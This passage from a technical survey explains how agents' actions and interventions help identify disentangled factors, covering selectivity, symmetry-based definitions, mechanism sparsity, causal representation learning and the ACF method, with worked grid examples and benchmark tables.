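The bound explains why selectivity rewards distinct and predictable effects, but mutual information does not explain why it separates x from y. Suppose the agent follows one of two policies with equal probability, "right" or "up". The next position reveals which one it followed, so the mutual information is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. This is true of every code that keeps the position. With the score from the numbered version, however, $\mathcal{S}$ equals $\ln(2\,\mathrm{sel})$:

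| Rotation | Mutual information | $\mathcal{S}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10° | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 45° | 0.69 | 0 |

The preference for the code (x, y) comes entirely from the gap between the bound and the mutual information. A more flexible score could close this gap for every rotation, and the preference would disappear. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) argues generally that smooth invertible maps leave mutual information unchanged, and shows that maximising a tighter bound can produce a worse representation.

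The program estimates the denominator of $\mathcal{S}$ by averaging over a batch of vectors, 256 or 1,024 in the later experiments. The batch includes the vector the agent followed, so the estimate has the same form as InfoNCE, a widely used bound on mutual information. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) shows that InfoNCE cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, which is about 5.5 nats for 256 vectors. Distinguishing four pushes takes only $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats, so the limit doesn't matter in these small worlds, but it would with thousands of distinguishable effects.

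### MazeBase with redundant actions

Thomas, Bengio and co-authors tested the vector version in MazeBase, a collection of simple 2D games. They did not try to win the games. The agent is a red circle in a 64×64-pixel image, and orange blocks obstruct it. To make separation harder, the researchers added a duplicate "up" action and a "down and left" action to the four usual moves, and limited the code to two latent variables.

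They sampled 1,000 changes in the code and found four main clusters, one for each direction. Both "up" actions correctly fell into the same cluster, since they have the same effect. The diagonal action had no significant cluster of its own, which they attribute to the "down" and "left" features already accounting for it.

A fifth cluster for a diagonal move would have allowed higher mutual information, since such a move has its own recognisable result. The maximum would have risen from $\ln 4$ to $\ln 5$, or by 0.22 nats. The generator's last layer may explain why no fifth cluster appeared. It keeps every coordinate of $\phi$ between −1 and 1, which for two latent variables gives a square, and the four clusters sat at its corners. Left and right undo each other, so they lie at opposite corners, as do up and down. The change for "down and left" is the sum of two neighbouring corners, such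 as (0, −2), which lies outside the square, so the generator cannot produce it.

With this arrangement, every move also changes both latent variables. The positions x and y vary along perpendicular diagonals of the code space, so we can recover each one by projecting the code onto its diagonal. The individual coordinates remain entangled until we rotate the code by 45 degrees.

The separated directions were useful for prediction. Adding the change for "right" to the code of any image and decoding the result produced an image of the agent one step to the right. Thomas, Bengio and co-authors could also use the difference between a start and a goal to find which moves were needed, though not their order. They caution that this is not enough for general planning, because the code does not describe changes that the agent doesn't cause, such as the behaviour of other agents.

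### Three-step policies

In the next experiment, Thomas and colleagues let each vector $\phi$ name a policy that lasts three steps. They used the score $A = \max\{0, \langle h' - h, \phi \rangle\}$, which is large when the change in the code points in the direction of the vector. They also trained a network $T_\theta$ to predict the code three steps ahead, with the loss

$$\lVert h_{t+3} - T_\theta(h_t, \phi) \rVert^2.$$

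This loss compares codes and never pixels. When they decoded the prediction for one vector, the image matched the position the agent actually reached.

Some vectors also corresponded to behaviour beyond movement. In a five-step example from a 4×4 maze, an agent moved two squares down and then repeatedly toggled a switch. When a random action, which the training procedure occasionally inserts, moved the agent off the switch, the policy brought it back and continued toggling.

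However, Thomas and colleagues consistently found that the generator produced only a subset of the possible changes, a failure known as mode collapse. On an open grid, three single steps can end at 16 different positions, so a complete set would need at least 16 distinguishable vectors. The objective rewards variety, since the mutual information can't exceed 0.69 nats with two distinguishable effects, compared with 1.39 with four. The optimisation is therefore at least partly responsible for the collapse.

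They listed collapse as one of several sources of instability. Policies that should have stayed random often settled too early on one action, and the model's many parts left many hyperparameters to tune. They added an entropy term to keep the policies random. They also multiplied the inputs of the generator and policy networks together instead of concatenating them, because the networks otherwise often ignored one input. Neither change eliminated the instability, and they suggested that the requirement of strict separation might be too strong and "should maybe be relaxed".

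Unsupervised skill discovery, in which agents learn varied behaviour without a task reward, uses a similar objective and has a related problem. A typical method maximises the mutual information between a random skill vector and the states the agent visits. According to *COLLIE* (2026), this can produce varied behaviour but does not encourage exploration, so the skills may hardly move the agent. Slightly different positions are enough for an observer to tell the skills apart. Later methods add a reward for visiting varied states or for covering distance.

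*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) comes closest to selectivity. It splits the skill vector into components, rewards each one for affecting a single factor of the state, and penalises its effects on the others. But it starts from a state already divided into factors, whereas Bengio, Thomas and co-authors tried to learn that division from pixels. Controlling the factors separately can be difficult even when they are given. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) reports that dependencies between state factors can cause conflicts between the behaviours, and assigns a weight to each factor to manage these conflicts.

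## What actions reveal that still observations do not

Thomas and co-authors showed experimentally that selectivity favours the code (x, y) when the agent has straight pushes, but they did not prove that a learner with enough data must find this code. Later theoretical papers prove results of this kind, state what the learner must know about each action, and cover factors that depend on one another.

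### Factors defined by symmetries

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Irina Higgins and co-workers, defines factors by the transformations that change them. It uses "symmetry" for a transformation that changes some properties of the world and leaves others as they were. Moving the square sideways, for example, leaves its vertical position unchanged. The symmetries must form a group, which means that we can combine any two of them and undo each one. On an ordinary grid, a push at the edge can't always be undone. A push to the right moves a square from column 9 to column 10 but leaves a square in column 10 where it is, so a square that ends up in column 10 could have started in either column. The standard example therefore uses a grid that wraps around, so that a square pushed past column 10 reappears in column 0.

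Suppose the horizontal moves form one group and the vertical moves another. A code $h(s)$ for the state $s$ is then disentangled if it meets three conditions:

1. Every symmetry $g$ has a definite effect on codes.
2. Moving the square and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying that effect: $h(g \cdot s) = g \cdot h(s)$.
3. The code splits into two parts, one that only horizontal moves change and one that only vertical moves change.

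The code (x, y) meets all three conditions, with a push to the right adding 1 to x modulo 11. The code made of y and x + y modulo 11 fails the third condition, because a vertical move changes both parts. But we can also divide the same set of moves into horizontal moves and moves along one diagonal, which raise y and lower x by the same amount. Under that division, the second code is disentangled and (x, y) is not. Whether a code is disentangled therefore depends on the chosen division, just as the outcome of selectivity depends on the available pushes.

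### Different worlds that produce the same images

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images cannot determine a code that meets this definition. Their example is an object that changes colour when the agent acts. The colours cycle from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds contain the same three images, so an observer cannot distinguish them from stills alone. A single recorded action is enough to distinguish them, because it shows whether red turns into green or blue.

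The proof generalises this. Suppose a code meets the definition in the first world, and some action in a second world leads from some state to a different next state than it does in the first. Applying the action's learned effect to that state's code gives the code for the next state in the first world, which is wrong in the second. This step assumes that different states have different codes. Without that assumption, a useless code that gives every image the same value would meet all three conditions in every world.

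Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of alternative worlds, based on the orders in which an action could run through the states. For three colours the bound is five, which is too high. Orders such as red-green-blue and green-blue-red describe the same cycle, so only one alternative exists, which is enough for the theorem.

The result is narrower than the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, in which images do not determine the factors themselves. Here both worlds have the same factors, and the images leave open only how actions change them. Stills are unsurprisingly insufficient, since the definition includes the effects of actions. The result does not imply that a model trained on stills will fail to find x and y.

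### Forward-VAE and the wrap-around plane

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues simulated a round agent on a wrap-around plane and trained a VAE on still images of it, gradually raising the VAE's capacity as Burgess and colleagues had proposed. The VAE's two latent variables matched the agent's horizontal and vertical positions up to scale. A second network then learned how the agent's four moves change these variables from transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. It also learned the jump at the edge of the plane.

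They also wanted a code on which every action has a linear effect, since this should make prediction easier. Two latent variables cannot provide it. Suppose that $h_1$ encodes the column, and that a push to the right changes it to $\alpha h_1 + \beta$. After eleven pushes the square is back where it started, so

$$\alpha^{11} h_1 + \beta\,(1 + \alpha + \dots + \alpha^{10}) = h_1.$$

If $h_1$ takes at least two values, this requires $\alpha^{11} = 1$, so $\alpha = 1$ and $11\beta = 0$. The push then moves the square but leaves $h_1$ unchanged. With an even number of columns, $\alpha = -1$ is also possible, and the published proof does not cover this case. But $h_1$ would then alternate between only two values, too few to record the column.

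Two variables per axis solve the problem. We can place the eleven columns evenly around a circle, with column $x$ at $(\cos(2\pi x/11), \sin(2\pi x/11))$. A push to the right then rotates the point by about 33 degrees, which is a linear operation. The whole plane therefore needs four latent variables. Each depends on only one factor, so the code is disentangled, though its completeness score (the C in DCI) would be lower because it uses two variables per factor.

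When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave the VAE four latent variables and trained it on stills, it used two and ignored the others. Their Forward-VAE, which learns from transitions, did find the four-variable code. It has a matrix $A_a$ for each action and adds a prediction error to the usual VAE loss:

$$\lVert A_a h_t - h_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

The learned matrices differed from the ideal rotations by a mean squared error of the order of $10^{-4}$.

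In this experiment, the transitions made the code predictable, but the separation of x and y came from knowing beforehand which action moves which coordinate. The researchers had fixed most entries of each matrix in advance, so that horizontal actions could change only the first two variables and vertical actions only the last two. When they let the model learn the full matrices, the actions still had linear effects, but the latent variables mixed x and y.

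Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also tested whether the codes help a classifier predict which action connects two images. The two-variable code did best with little data, and the four-variable code did best with a very simple classifier. With enough data and a flexible classifier, accuracy reached 100% with every code, including a plain autoencoder's. They note that the symmetry-based definition of disentangling is hard to apply to richer worlds. An obstacle breaks the symmetry for an agent near it, and an irreversible action, such as eating an item, does not belong to any group.

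### Choosing the code with the fewest arrows

Nonlinear ICA can use the action as its auxiliary variable without assuming any symmetry. But actions often only shift a factor's mean, and if the factors are Gaussian, iVAE then cannot distinguish the true factors from a rotated version of them.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, break this tie by assuming that each action affects few factors. In the earlier example with means (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), the second condition changes only the first factor's mean and the third changes only the second factor's mean. After a 45-degree rotation, the means are (0, 0), (2.1, 2.1) and (−2.1, 2.1), so each of these conditions changes both. If we draw an arrow from each condition to every variable it affects, the true model has two arrows and the rotated model has four.

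The full model describes a sequence of images. Each factor's distribution depends on some of the earlier factors and actions, and the factors at any one moment are independent given the past. One graph records which actions affect which factors, and a second records which past factors affect which later ones. A VAE is trained on the images and actions without being given either graph. It learns the code, the dynamics and both graphs together, with a penalty on the number of arrows in the graphs.

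To understand why this works, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the true factors with respect to the latent variables. If the learned model fits perfectly, its log-density equals the true one plus a volume term that does not depend on the action. Differentiating with respect to the action removes that term:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log \hat p(h \mid a)}{\partial h\,\partial a} = J^\top\,\frac{\partial^2 \log p(s \mid a)}{\partial s\,\partial a}.$$

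Both sides are matrices with one row per variable and one column per component of the action, and an entry can differ from zero only where the graph has an arrow. If $a_1$ shifts x, $a_2$ shifts y, and both factors have variance 1, the matrix of second derivatives on the right is the identity, so the left side is $J^\top$. For a rotated code, $J$ has no zeros, so the graph needs all four arrows. If the learner may use only two arrows, it must find an invertible $J$ with two zeros, so each factor depends on one latent variable.

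Lachapelle and colleagues describe their theory as, loosely, a formal justification for the approach of Thomas and co-authors, which also relies on actions that each affect one factor.

### Which factors stay mixed

The 2021 theorem required distributions from the exponential family and a graph that separates every factor. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) removed both requirements in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. For any graph, they derived which factors a model can still mix when it fits perfectly with the fewest arrows. Based on actions alone, the latent variable for factor $i$ can also depend on factor $j$ only if every action that affects $i$ also affects $j$.

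Their example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, whose factors are the three horizontal positions. The only action turns the robot's wheels and affects nothing else in the scene, so one latent variable must record the robot's position alone. No action affects the tree or the ball, so the guarantee does not cover their positions, and the other latent variables may mix all three.

A learner can separate factors even if every action affects more than one of them. Suppose there are three factors and three actions, the first affecting factors 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 2 and 3. A different pair of actions then affects each factor, so no factor's set of actions contains another's, and the learner can separate all three.

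This works only if an action that affects two factors does so in varying proportions. A diagonal push does not, because it always shifts x and y by the same amount. With one push along each diagonal, the code (x + y, x − y) needs two arrows from actions to variables and (x, y) needs four, so the sparsest code is the entangled one. Selectivity also favors the entangled code in this case.

Dynamics can replace actions. In the scene with the tree, each object's position depends on its own past, the tree affects the robot and ball when they bump into it, and the robot pushes the ball. Any influence between two objects goes in only one direction, and this is enough for complete disentanglement without any action. If the robot also follows the ball, the two affect each other and their positions may stay mixed. Adding the wheel action then isolates the robot's variable, though the ball's variable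 may still contain the robot's position.

Here too, the influence must vary enough, or the fewest arrows can point to the wrong code. Suppose the square's coordinates pull on each other symmetrically:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.4y_t + a_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.4x_t + 0.5y_t + \text{noise}.$$

The true graph has five arrows, four between past and present positions and one from the action. But x + y is 0.9 times its past value plus the push and noise, and x − y is 0.1 times its past value plus the push and noise. The entangled code therefore needs only four arrows, two from the past and two from the action. The theorem excludes this case because linear dynamics affect the next position in the same way at every moment. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic dynamics are complex enough, but a researcher cannot check whether this is true of hidden factors before recovering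 them.

The experiments used simulated vectors, not images. A random neural network turned ten factors into 20 observed numbers, and actions or past factors shifted the mean of each factor. With a suitable penalty on arrows, the method had a clearly higher MCC than iVAE and β-TCVAE, but without the penalty it did about as well as they did. Most of the competing methods had a high $R^2$ and a low MCC, which means they recovered a linear mixture of the factors. The penalty still helped on most data sets that violated the theorem's conditions, but it helped less.

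### Interventions on factors that cause one another

Mechanism sparsity allows factors to depend on one another through the past, but not within a single moment. Causal representation learning usually allows dependence within a moment as well. It assumes the factors form a causal graph, so y may depend on x in every image, and it learns from interventions. A soft intervention changes how a factor depends on its causes. A hard, or perfect, intervention cuts the factor off from its causes and draws it from a new distribution. A do-intervention sets the factor to a fixed value.

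We can use the square to see how interventions separate dependent factors. Let x and y be its distances from the centre, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals 0.9x plus noise with variance 0.19. Their correlation is 0.9. Now suppose an agent ignores x and draws y from a standard normal distribution. The log-ratio of the new density to the old one is

$$\frac{(y - 0.9x)^2}{0.38} - \frac{y^2}{2} + \text{constant},$$

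which still depends on both factors. Suppose a second intervention draws y with variance 4 instead. The log-ratio of the two interventional densities is $\tfrac{3}{8}y^2 - \ln 2$, which depends only on y. The distribution of x is the same under both interventions, so it cancels, however strongly x and y are correlated in ordinary images. The mixing function cancels too, as in nonlinear ICA.

This explains why theorems for general mixing functions often require two interventions per factor. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that a pair of distinct perfect interventions on each factor is enough to identify any number of factors, even if nobody knows which factor an intervention targets. With exactly two factors, ordinary data and one perfect intervention per factor are enough, apart from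 special cases. All solutions that fit the data agree on how strongly the factors influence one another.

Burak Varıcı and co-authors (2025) turned the idea into a training objective based on the score, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the code. Between two interventions on y, the score differs only in the y coordinate, so the objective rewards codes in which each pair of interventions changes the score in only one coordinate.

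Restricting the mixing function reduces the number of interventions needed. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that this function is a polynomial, which lets an autoencoder with a polynomial decoder recover the factors up to a linear mixture. One do-intervention per factor then separates the factors. For example, if the agent places the square in column 3 in many images while the row varies, the only weighted sums of x and y that stay constant across these images are multiples of x. The paper's experiments on this setting used simulated polynomials of degree 2 and 3.

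Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, study how to recover the causal graph between hidden variables without assuming that the number of variables is known. This requires at most one intervention per hidden variable, and the target of each intervention may be unknown.

Phillip Lippe and co-authors developed two methods for image sequences. CITRIS (2022) needs a record of which factors the agent targeted at each time step, but BISCUIT (2023) does not. BISCUIT assumes that an action affects each factor through an unknown yes-or-no variable, which indicates whether the agent interacted with that factor. For example, a robot arm either touches an object or misses it. The model learns these variables together with the factors. Both methods let factors influence one another over time, and a follow-up to CITRIS also lets them do so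 within a time step. Lippe and co-authors tested the methods on computer-generated images.

The requirements compare as follows:

| Work | Knowledge of the target | Interventions or actions needed | Dependence between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lachapelle and colleagues | None | Enough that no factor's set of actions contains another's | Through the past |
| Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues | Which images share a target | One do-intervention per factor | Any |
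| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | None | Two perfect ones per factor, or one if there are two factors | Causal |
| Varıcı and co-authors | Which interventions form a pair | Two hard ones per factor | Causal |
| CITRIS | Targets at every time step | Enough that no two factors always change together | Through the past |
| BISCUIT | None | Enough that each factor has its own pattern of interactions | Through the past |

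### Ratios between actions, and actions never tried

Many of these theorems compare the distribution of the factors under one action with their distribution under another. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a general framework on the log-ratio of these two distributions, where the action can also be an intervention or any other auxiliary variable. If two models produce the same images under every observed action, some map between their codes must preserve these ratios, so identifying the factors means working out which maps can do so. The framework reproduces known results from nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning once we add the specific arguments of each. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues describe the theorem behind their method, which the next section covers, as a special case of the results on sparsity and single-factor interventions.

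The ratios also determine when a model can predict the effects of actions it has never observed. Suppose the data include sideways pushes and upward pushes but never both together. If the log-ratio for a combined push is the sum of the two separate log-ratios, up to a constant, then a model with this additive structure that matches the images for each push also matches them for the combination. If the pushes interact, for example because the square slips when pushed from two sides, data on the separate pushes are not enough to determine their combined effect.

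### Tests on robot images and cells

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni et al., 2026) points out that the theorems for general mixing functions need many conditions to hold at once. Each intervention must change exactly one factor and cut it off from its causes, the interventions must come in distinct pairs, the samples must be independent, and the learner must know the number of factors. A robot's video violates several of these conditions because successive frames resemble each other and moving one joint tends to disturb the rest.

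They therefore aim to separate the group of factors that the interventions affect from the factors that no intervention affects. An intervention may be soft, have unknown targets and change several factors. Instead of the earlier requirements on interventions, the theorem requires that no factor in the group has a cause outside the group, and that the interventions together change the score in as many independent directions as the group has factors. If the interventions on the square always change both x and y and never its brightness, the theorem can separate position from brightness but may leave x and y mixed. Dingling Yao and co-authors (2025) had proved a complementary result for recovering the factors that stay unchanged.

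Acartürk and colleagues tested both kinds of method on simulated images of a six-joint robot arm, seen from two cameras. The second camera matters because the arm can hide one of its own joints from the first, and no method can recover an angle that the images do not show.

In the first test, the data met all the older conditions, and the researchers used Varıcı and co-authors' objective. The mean squared error ranged from 0.015 to 0.217 squared radians across the joints, so typical errors were between 7 and 27 degrees. RoboPEPP, a supervised method, was more accurate on four of the six joints when it had labels for about 6,500 poses, 5% of the data. With labels for all the data, its typical errors were 2 to 6 degrees. The causal method used no labels in training, but the researchers fit a scale and an offset for each joint on 1,000 separate samples before measuring the error.

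In the second test, a controller moved one joint by at least 0.5 radians per video and the others by small amounts. The model had 32 latent variables, and the training objective penalised score differences outside six chosen ones. These six variables explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% without the penalty. However, the penalty reduced the share explained by all 32 variables together from 77% to 67%. The interventions affected all six joints, so the test measured whether information about the joints collects in six variables, but not whether the joints separate from one another or from other parts of a scene. The results come from a single random seed.

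Acartürk and colleagues write that the field needs to start using real-world data. In one example from biology, Romain Lopez and co-workers (2023) applied the sparsity principle to measurements of single cells. Lachapelle and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models with sparse mechanisms adapt faster to unseen interventions. But nobody knows the true factors of a cell, so faster adaptation cannot confirm that the model has found them.

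## Comparing each action with doing nothing

Many identifiability theorems rely on comparing two actions, and Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF) is a learning method based on one such comparison. It compares the outcome of each action with the natural dynamics, or how the environment evolves when the agent does nothing. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues published ACF in October 2025 and presented a revised version in August 2026.

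The idea was introduced with the example of a desk lamp that has two switches. One turns the lamp on or off, and the other changes the bulb between warm and cold light. The lamp may also flicker or change colour by itself, but much less often. Suppose the light goes on or off in 1% of the seconds when nobody touches the lamp and in 99% of the seconds after someone presses the power switch, while the colour changes in 1% of seconds in both cases. Pressing the power switch then makes a change in power 99 times as likely but doesn't affect the probability of a colour change. Comparing recordings made with and without the press therefore isolates the on/off factor, and pressing the other switch isolates colour in the same way. The method can't isolate the lamp's weight or shape, because neither switch affects them.

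### Removing what would have happened anyway

Selectivity counts every change in the code, including changes the agent did not cause. If the square on the grid drifts up by one pixel per step, a push to the right moves it diagonally. Both variables of the code (x, y) then change by 1, and the selectivity of the first is only 0.5. In the code (x + y, x − y), a push to the right changes only the first variable and a push to the left changes only the second. Both variables reach a selectivity of 1, so the drift makes the entangled code score higher than (x, y).

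ACF assumes that the agent has an action $a_0$, called a no-op, that leaves the environment to itself. Let $\Psi(s, a)$ be the set of factors that action $a$ affects in state $s$. All other factors follow the natural dynamics:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i \in \Psi(s,a)} p(s'_i \mid s, a) \prod_{j \notin \Psi(s,a)} p(s'_j \mid s, a_0).$$

If the action affects only factor $k$, every other factor has the same distribution under $a$ and under $a_0$, and cancels when we divide one by the other. The Jacobian of the mixing function cancels too, as in nonlinear ICA. This leaves

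$$\log \frac{p(o' \mid o, a)}{p(o' \mid o, a_0)} = \log \frac{p(s'_k \mid s, a)}{p(s'_k \mid s, a_0)}.$$

Suppose each coordinate of the drifting square also receives normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. The log-ratio for a push to the right is then $4(x' - x) - 2$, so a move of one column to the right is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely after the push as after the no-op. The formula doesn't include the vertical position or the drift.

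### One energy per latent variable

ACF has an encoder but no decoder. For each latent variable $i$, a network $E_i$ gives a score, called an energy, to that variable's next value, based on the current code and the action. The energies add up to an unnormalised log-probability:

$$p(h' \mid h, a) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i E_i(h'_i, a, h)\Big).$$

Because the sum has one term per latent variable, the model treats the next values as independent of one another given the current code and the action. Three losses train the encoder and the energies together:

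- The inverse loss trains the model to infer the action from two successive codes. The probability of action $a$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid h)\exp\big(\sum_i E_i(h'_i, a, h)\big)$, where $\pi$ is the rate at which the data contain that action.
- The forward loss is InfoNCE, the same bound on mutual information that selectivity resembles. The model must pick the true next code out of a batch of 128.
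- The ratio loss trains one yes-or-no classifier for each action except the no-op. Its log-odds are the energies for that action minus the energies for the no-op, plus a correction for how often each action occurs in the data.

A separate network estimates $\pi$ and has its own loss. Training minimises a weighted sum of all four, after adding noise to the codes.

The inverse and forward losses follow Markov State Abstractions (MSA), a 2021 method by Cameron Allen and co-authors. These losses keep the information needed to predict what actions do, but they do not determine how the code arranges it. Because the square's noise is normal with equal variance in both coordinates, a rotated code fits the data exactly as well as (x, y).

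Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues rely on the ratio loss to separate the factors, but the inverse loss already determines the same ratio. At the inverse loss's optimum, the energies for an action minus those for the no-op equal the log-ratio of the two outcomes. If each classifier compared its action only with the no-op, the ratio loss would have the same optimum and add no constraint. Any extra effect must come from how training reaches the optimum or from the choice of comparison data.

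### A theorem that assumes a sparse solution

The identifiability theorem has four conditions:

1. The set of possible states is connected, and the mixing function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
2. At least one action affects each factor, and its effect differs enough from the natural dynamics that the ratio changes with the factor's next value.
3. The energies match the log-probabilities of the next latent values.
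4. For each action, the difference between its energies and the no-op's varies with at most one latent variable.

If these hold, and the encoder is also smooth and invertible, each latent variable is an invertible function of one factor.

The proof differentiates the log-ratio with respect to the next factors. If $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the map from the factors to the code, the chain rule gives

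$$\nabla_{s'} \log \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{p(s' \mid s, a_0)} = J_h^\top\, \nabla_{h'} \sum_i \big[E_i(h'_i, a, h) - E_i(h'_i, a_0, h)\big].$$

The left side has one non-zero entry, because the action affects one factor. By condition 4, the gradient on the right also has one non-zero entry, at some position $r$. The right side is therefore a multiple of row $r$ of $J_h$, so that row has a single non-zero entry and latent variable $r$ depends on only one factor. Applying this argument to an action for each factor covers every row. Since the derivatives are continuous and the state space is connected, each latent variable depends on the same factor everywhere.

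For the square, the gradient for a push to the right is (4, 0) in the code (x, y). In the code rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (2.8, 2.8) for a push to the right and (2.8, −2.8) for an upward push. The rotated code satisfies the first three conditions and fails the fourth, so only the assumption that the learned solution is sparse rules it out.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss encourages such a solution, but they do not prove that training leads to it. They reason that each classifier must distinguish its action from all the others, which would be harder if two classifiers used the same latent variable. Each classifier should therefore learn to use the variable that its own action changes.

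The square example gives a reason for doubt. Suppose the data contain the four pushes and the no-op equally often. If the square has moved one column to the right and risen only by its usual drift, the odds are 5.8 to 1 that the action was "right" rather than one of the other four. If it has also risen one extra pixel, "up" becomes an equally good explanation and the odds drop to 0.9 to 1. The best classifier for "right" therefore uses the vertical position too. The proof assumes that each classifier's optimum is the ratio to the no-op, which for "right" does not depend on the vertical position, but that ratio is not the optimum when the comparison data include other actions. The argument about competing classifiers is therefore incomplete. The example does not refute the conjecture, because all the classifiers share the same energies and the other losses act on them as well.

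Lachapelle and colleagues, by contrast, penalise the number of arrows directly. Unlike most assumptions in this field, Condition 4 is one that researchers can check after training, because it concerns the trained energies and not the hidden factors.

The other conditions can be hard to meet. The equation above applies at one particular next state, so the proof needs, for each next state and each factor, some earlier state from which an action could have changed that factor. A game world fails this condition if it contains a key that the agent can pick up only from an adjacent square, because no action that leaves the agent far from the key can have affected it. The theorem also requires a connected, continuous state space, which rules out systems with discrete states, such as a lamp that is either on or off, or a game played on a grid.

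*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) does not assume a sparse solution. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the code of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Its theorem requires $2d + 1$ sufficiently varied actions for $d$ factors, much like the theorem for generalized contrastive learning (GCL).

The square's four pushes and the no-op are enough actions, but they only shift the mean of a normal distribution, so their effects do not vary enough. Some actions would also have to change how uncertain the outcome is, such as a hard push that makes the square's landing position less predictable. Liu and colleagues therefore built a model in which the action can change both the predicted mean and the predicted variance of each latent variable. They report better recovery of the hidden states on image benchmarks. Whether their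 condition holds depends on what the actions do in the environment, not on the result of training.

### Tests on four small worlds

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on images of 32×32 pixels from four environments:

- Grid2D is a continuous plane on which the agent moves up, down, left or right.
- FourRooms is a grid world in which the agent can also turn, so its direction is a third factor.
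- Taxi is a 5×5 grid where a taxi picks up a passenger and takes them to one of four goals.
- DoorKey is a grid world where the agent must fetch a key to open a door.

They compared ACF with GCL, MSA and DMS, their abbreviation for the mechanism sparsity method of Lachapelle and colleagues. All methods used the same encoder architecture and 150,000 transitions that covered the states and actions well. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and trained five seeds per setting.

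The score for a code came from the usual matrix of latent variables and true factors, filled with $R^2$ values. Each value came from a small network that predicts one factor from one variable. The variables were then reordered to make the diagonal as large as possible, so a perfect code has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

True factors that are related to each other inflate the entries off the diagonal, so the 2026 version corrects for this. If $b_j$ is the $R^2$ for predicting factor $j$ from all the other true factors, the corrected score is

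$$\frac{\max(R^2_{ij} - b_j,\, 0)}{1 - b_j}.$$

For example, if the other factors explain 40% of the variance in the passenger's position, a latent variable with an $R^2$ of 0.7 scores 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The table gives the mean corrected value on the diagonal, followed by the largest value off it.

| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 / 0.000 | 0.792 / 0.014 | 0.635 / 0.348 | 0.494 / 0.709 |
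| GCL | 0.982 / 0.002 | 0.151 / 0.083 | 0.532 / 0.526 | 0.402 / 0.457 |
| DMS | 0.632 / 0.072 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.215 / 0.221 | 0.220 / 0.517 |
| MSA | 0.521 / 0.874 | 0.081 / 0.061 | 0.281 / 0.313 | 0.128 / 0.310 |

ACF had the highest diagonal in every environment. On Grid2D, the closest of the four to the theorem's continuous setting, ACF recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, but so did GCL. MSA's scores there are consistent with both of its latent variables following the same coordinate.

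ACF had its clearest lead on FourRooms. The agent moves relative to the direction it faces, so "forward" changes its horizontal position when it faces east and its vertical position when it faces north. ACF allows for this because $\Psi(s, a)$ depends on the state. DMS learns a single graph for all states, so "forward" must have arrows to both positions. DMS had difficulty converging on this task.

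On DoorKey, ACF had the best diagonal but also the largest off-diagonal value, 0.709 compared with 0.457 for GCL. At least one latent variable therefore carried a lot of information about a factor it should not represent. The 2025 version reported the average of each latent variable's largest off-diagonal value instead of the single largest in the matrix. ACF scored 0.250 on this measure, but averaging makes one badly mixed variable easy to miss.

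A second set of scores measures how much worse a predictor of all the factors performs when one latent variable is left out. ACF did best on these overall, with a perfect result on Grid2D. But DMS scored 0.68 for compactness on FourRooms, above ACF's 0.64, even though DMS's latent variables predicted none of the factors. Compactness measures how few factors each latent variable encodes, so a representation that encodes almost nothing can score well.

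### The taxi and its passenger

ACF's diagonal score on Taxi was 0.635, well below its score on Grid2D. The passenger can move only inside the taxi, so any action that changes the passenger's position also changes the taxi's. This violates the theorem's condition that an action can isolate each factor.

Sparsity may even favour the wrong code here. If we consider only horizontal positions, with $t$ the taxi's and $p$ the passenger's, the true code $(t, p)$ changes in one variable when the taxi drives empty and in both when it carries the passenger. In the code $(t - p, p)$, driving changes only $t - p$ when the taxi is empty and only $p$ when the passenger is aboard, because $t - p$ then stays at 0. This code is sparser than the true one, since every drive changes exactly one variable, yet its first variable mixes the two positions. We can't tell from the scores whether ACF's remaining entanglement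 on Taxi takes this form.

Mixing of this kind would matter less if the code were still useful, so Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also tested planning. They froze each encoder, trained models on its codes to predict next states and rewards, and used them to choose actions in Taxi. Some of the models had to learn which variables depend on which and use only those dependencies. Over 20 episodes and five seeds, planning worked best with the true factors and second best with ACF. The models that learned dependencies did much better with ACF's codes than with those of the other methods, as we would expect if ACF separates the factors better.

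GCL's codes were slightly easier to predict than ACF's, but planning with them was worse. The researchers suggest that GCL lost information the task requires. A code can have a low prediction error because it leaves out the parts of a scene that are hard to predict.

### The door that never moves

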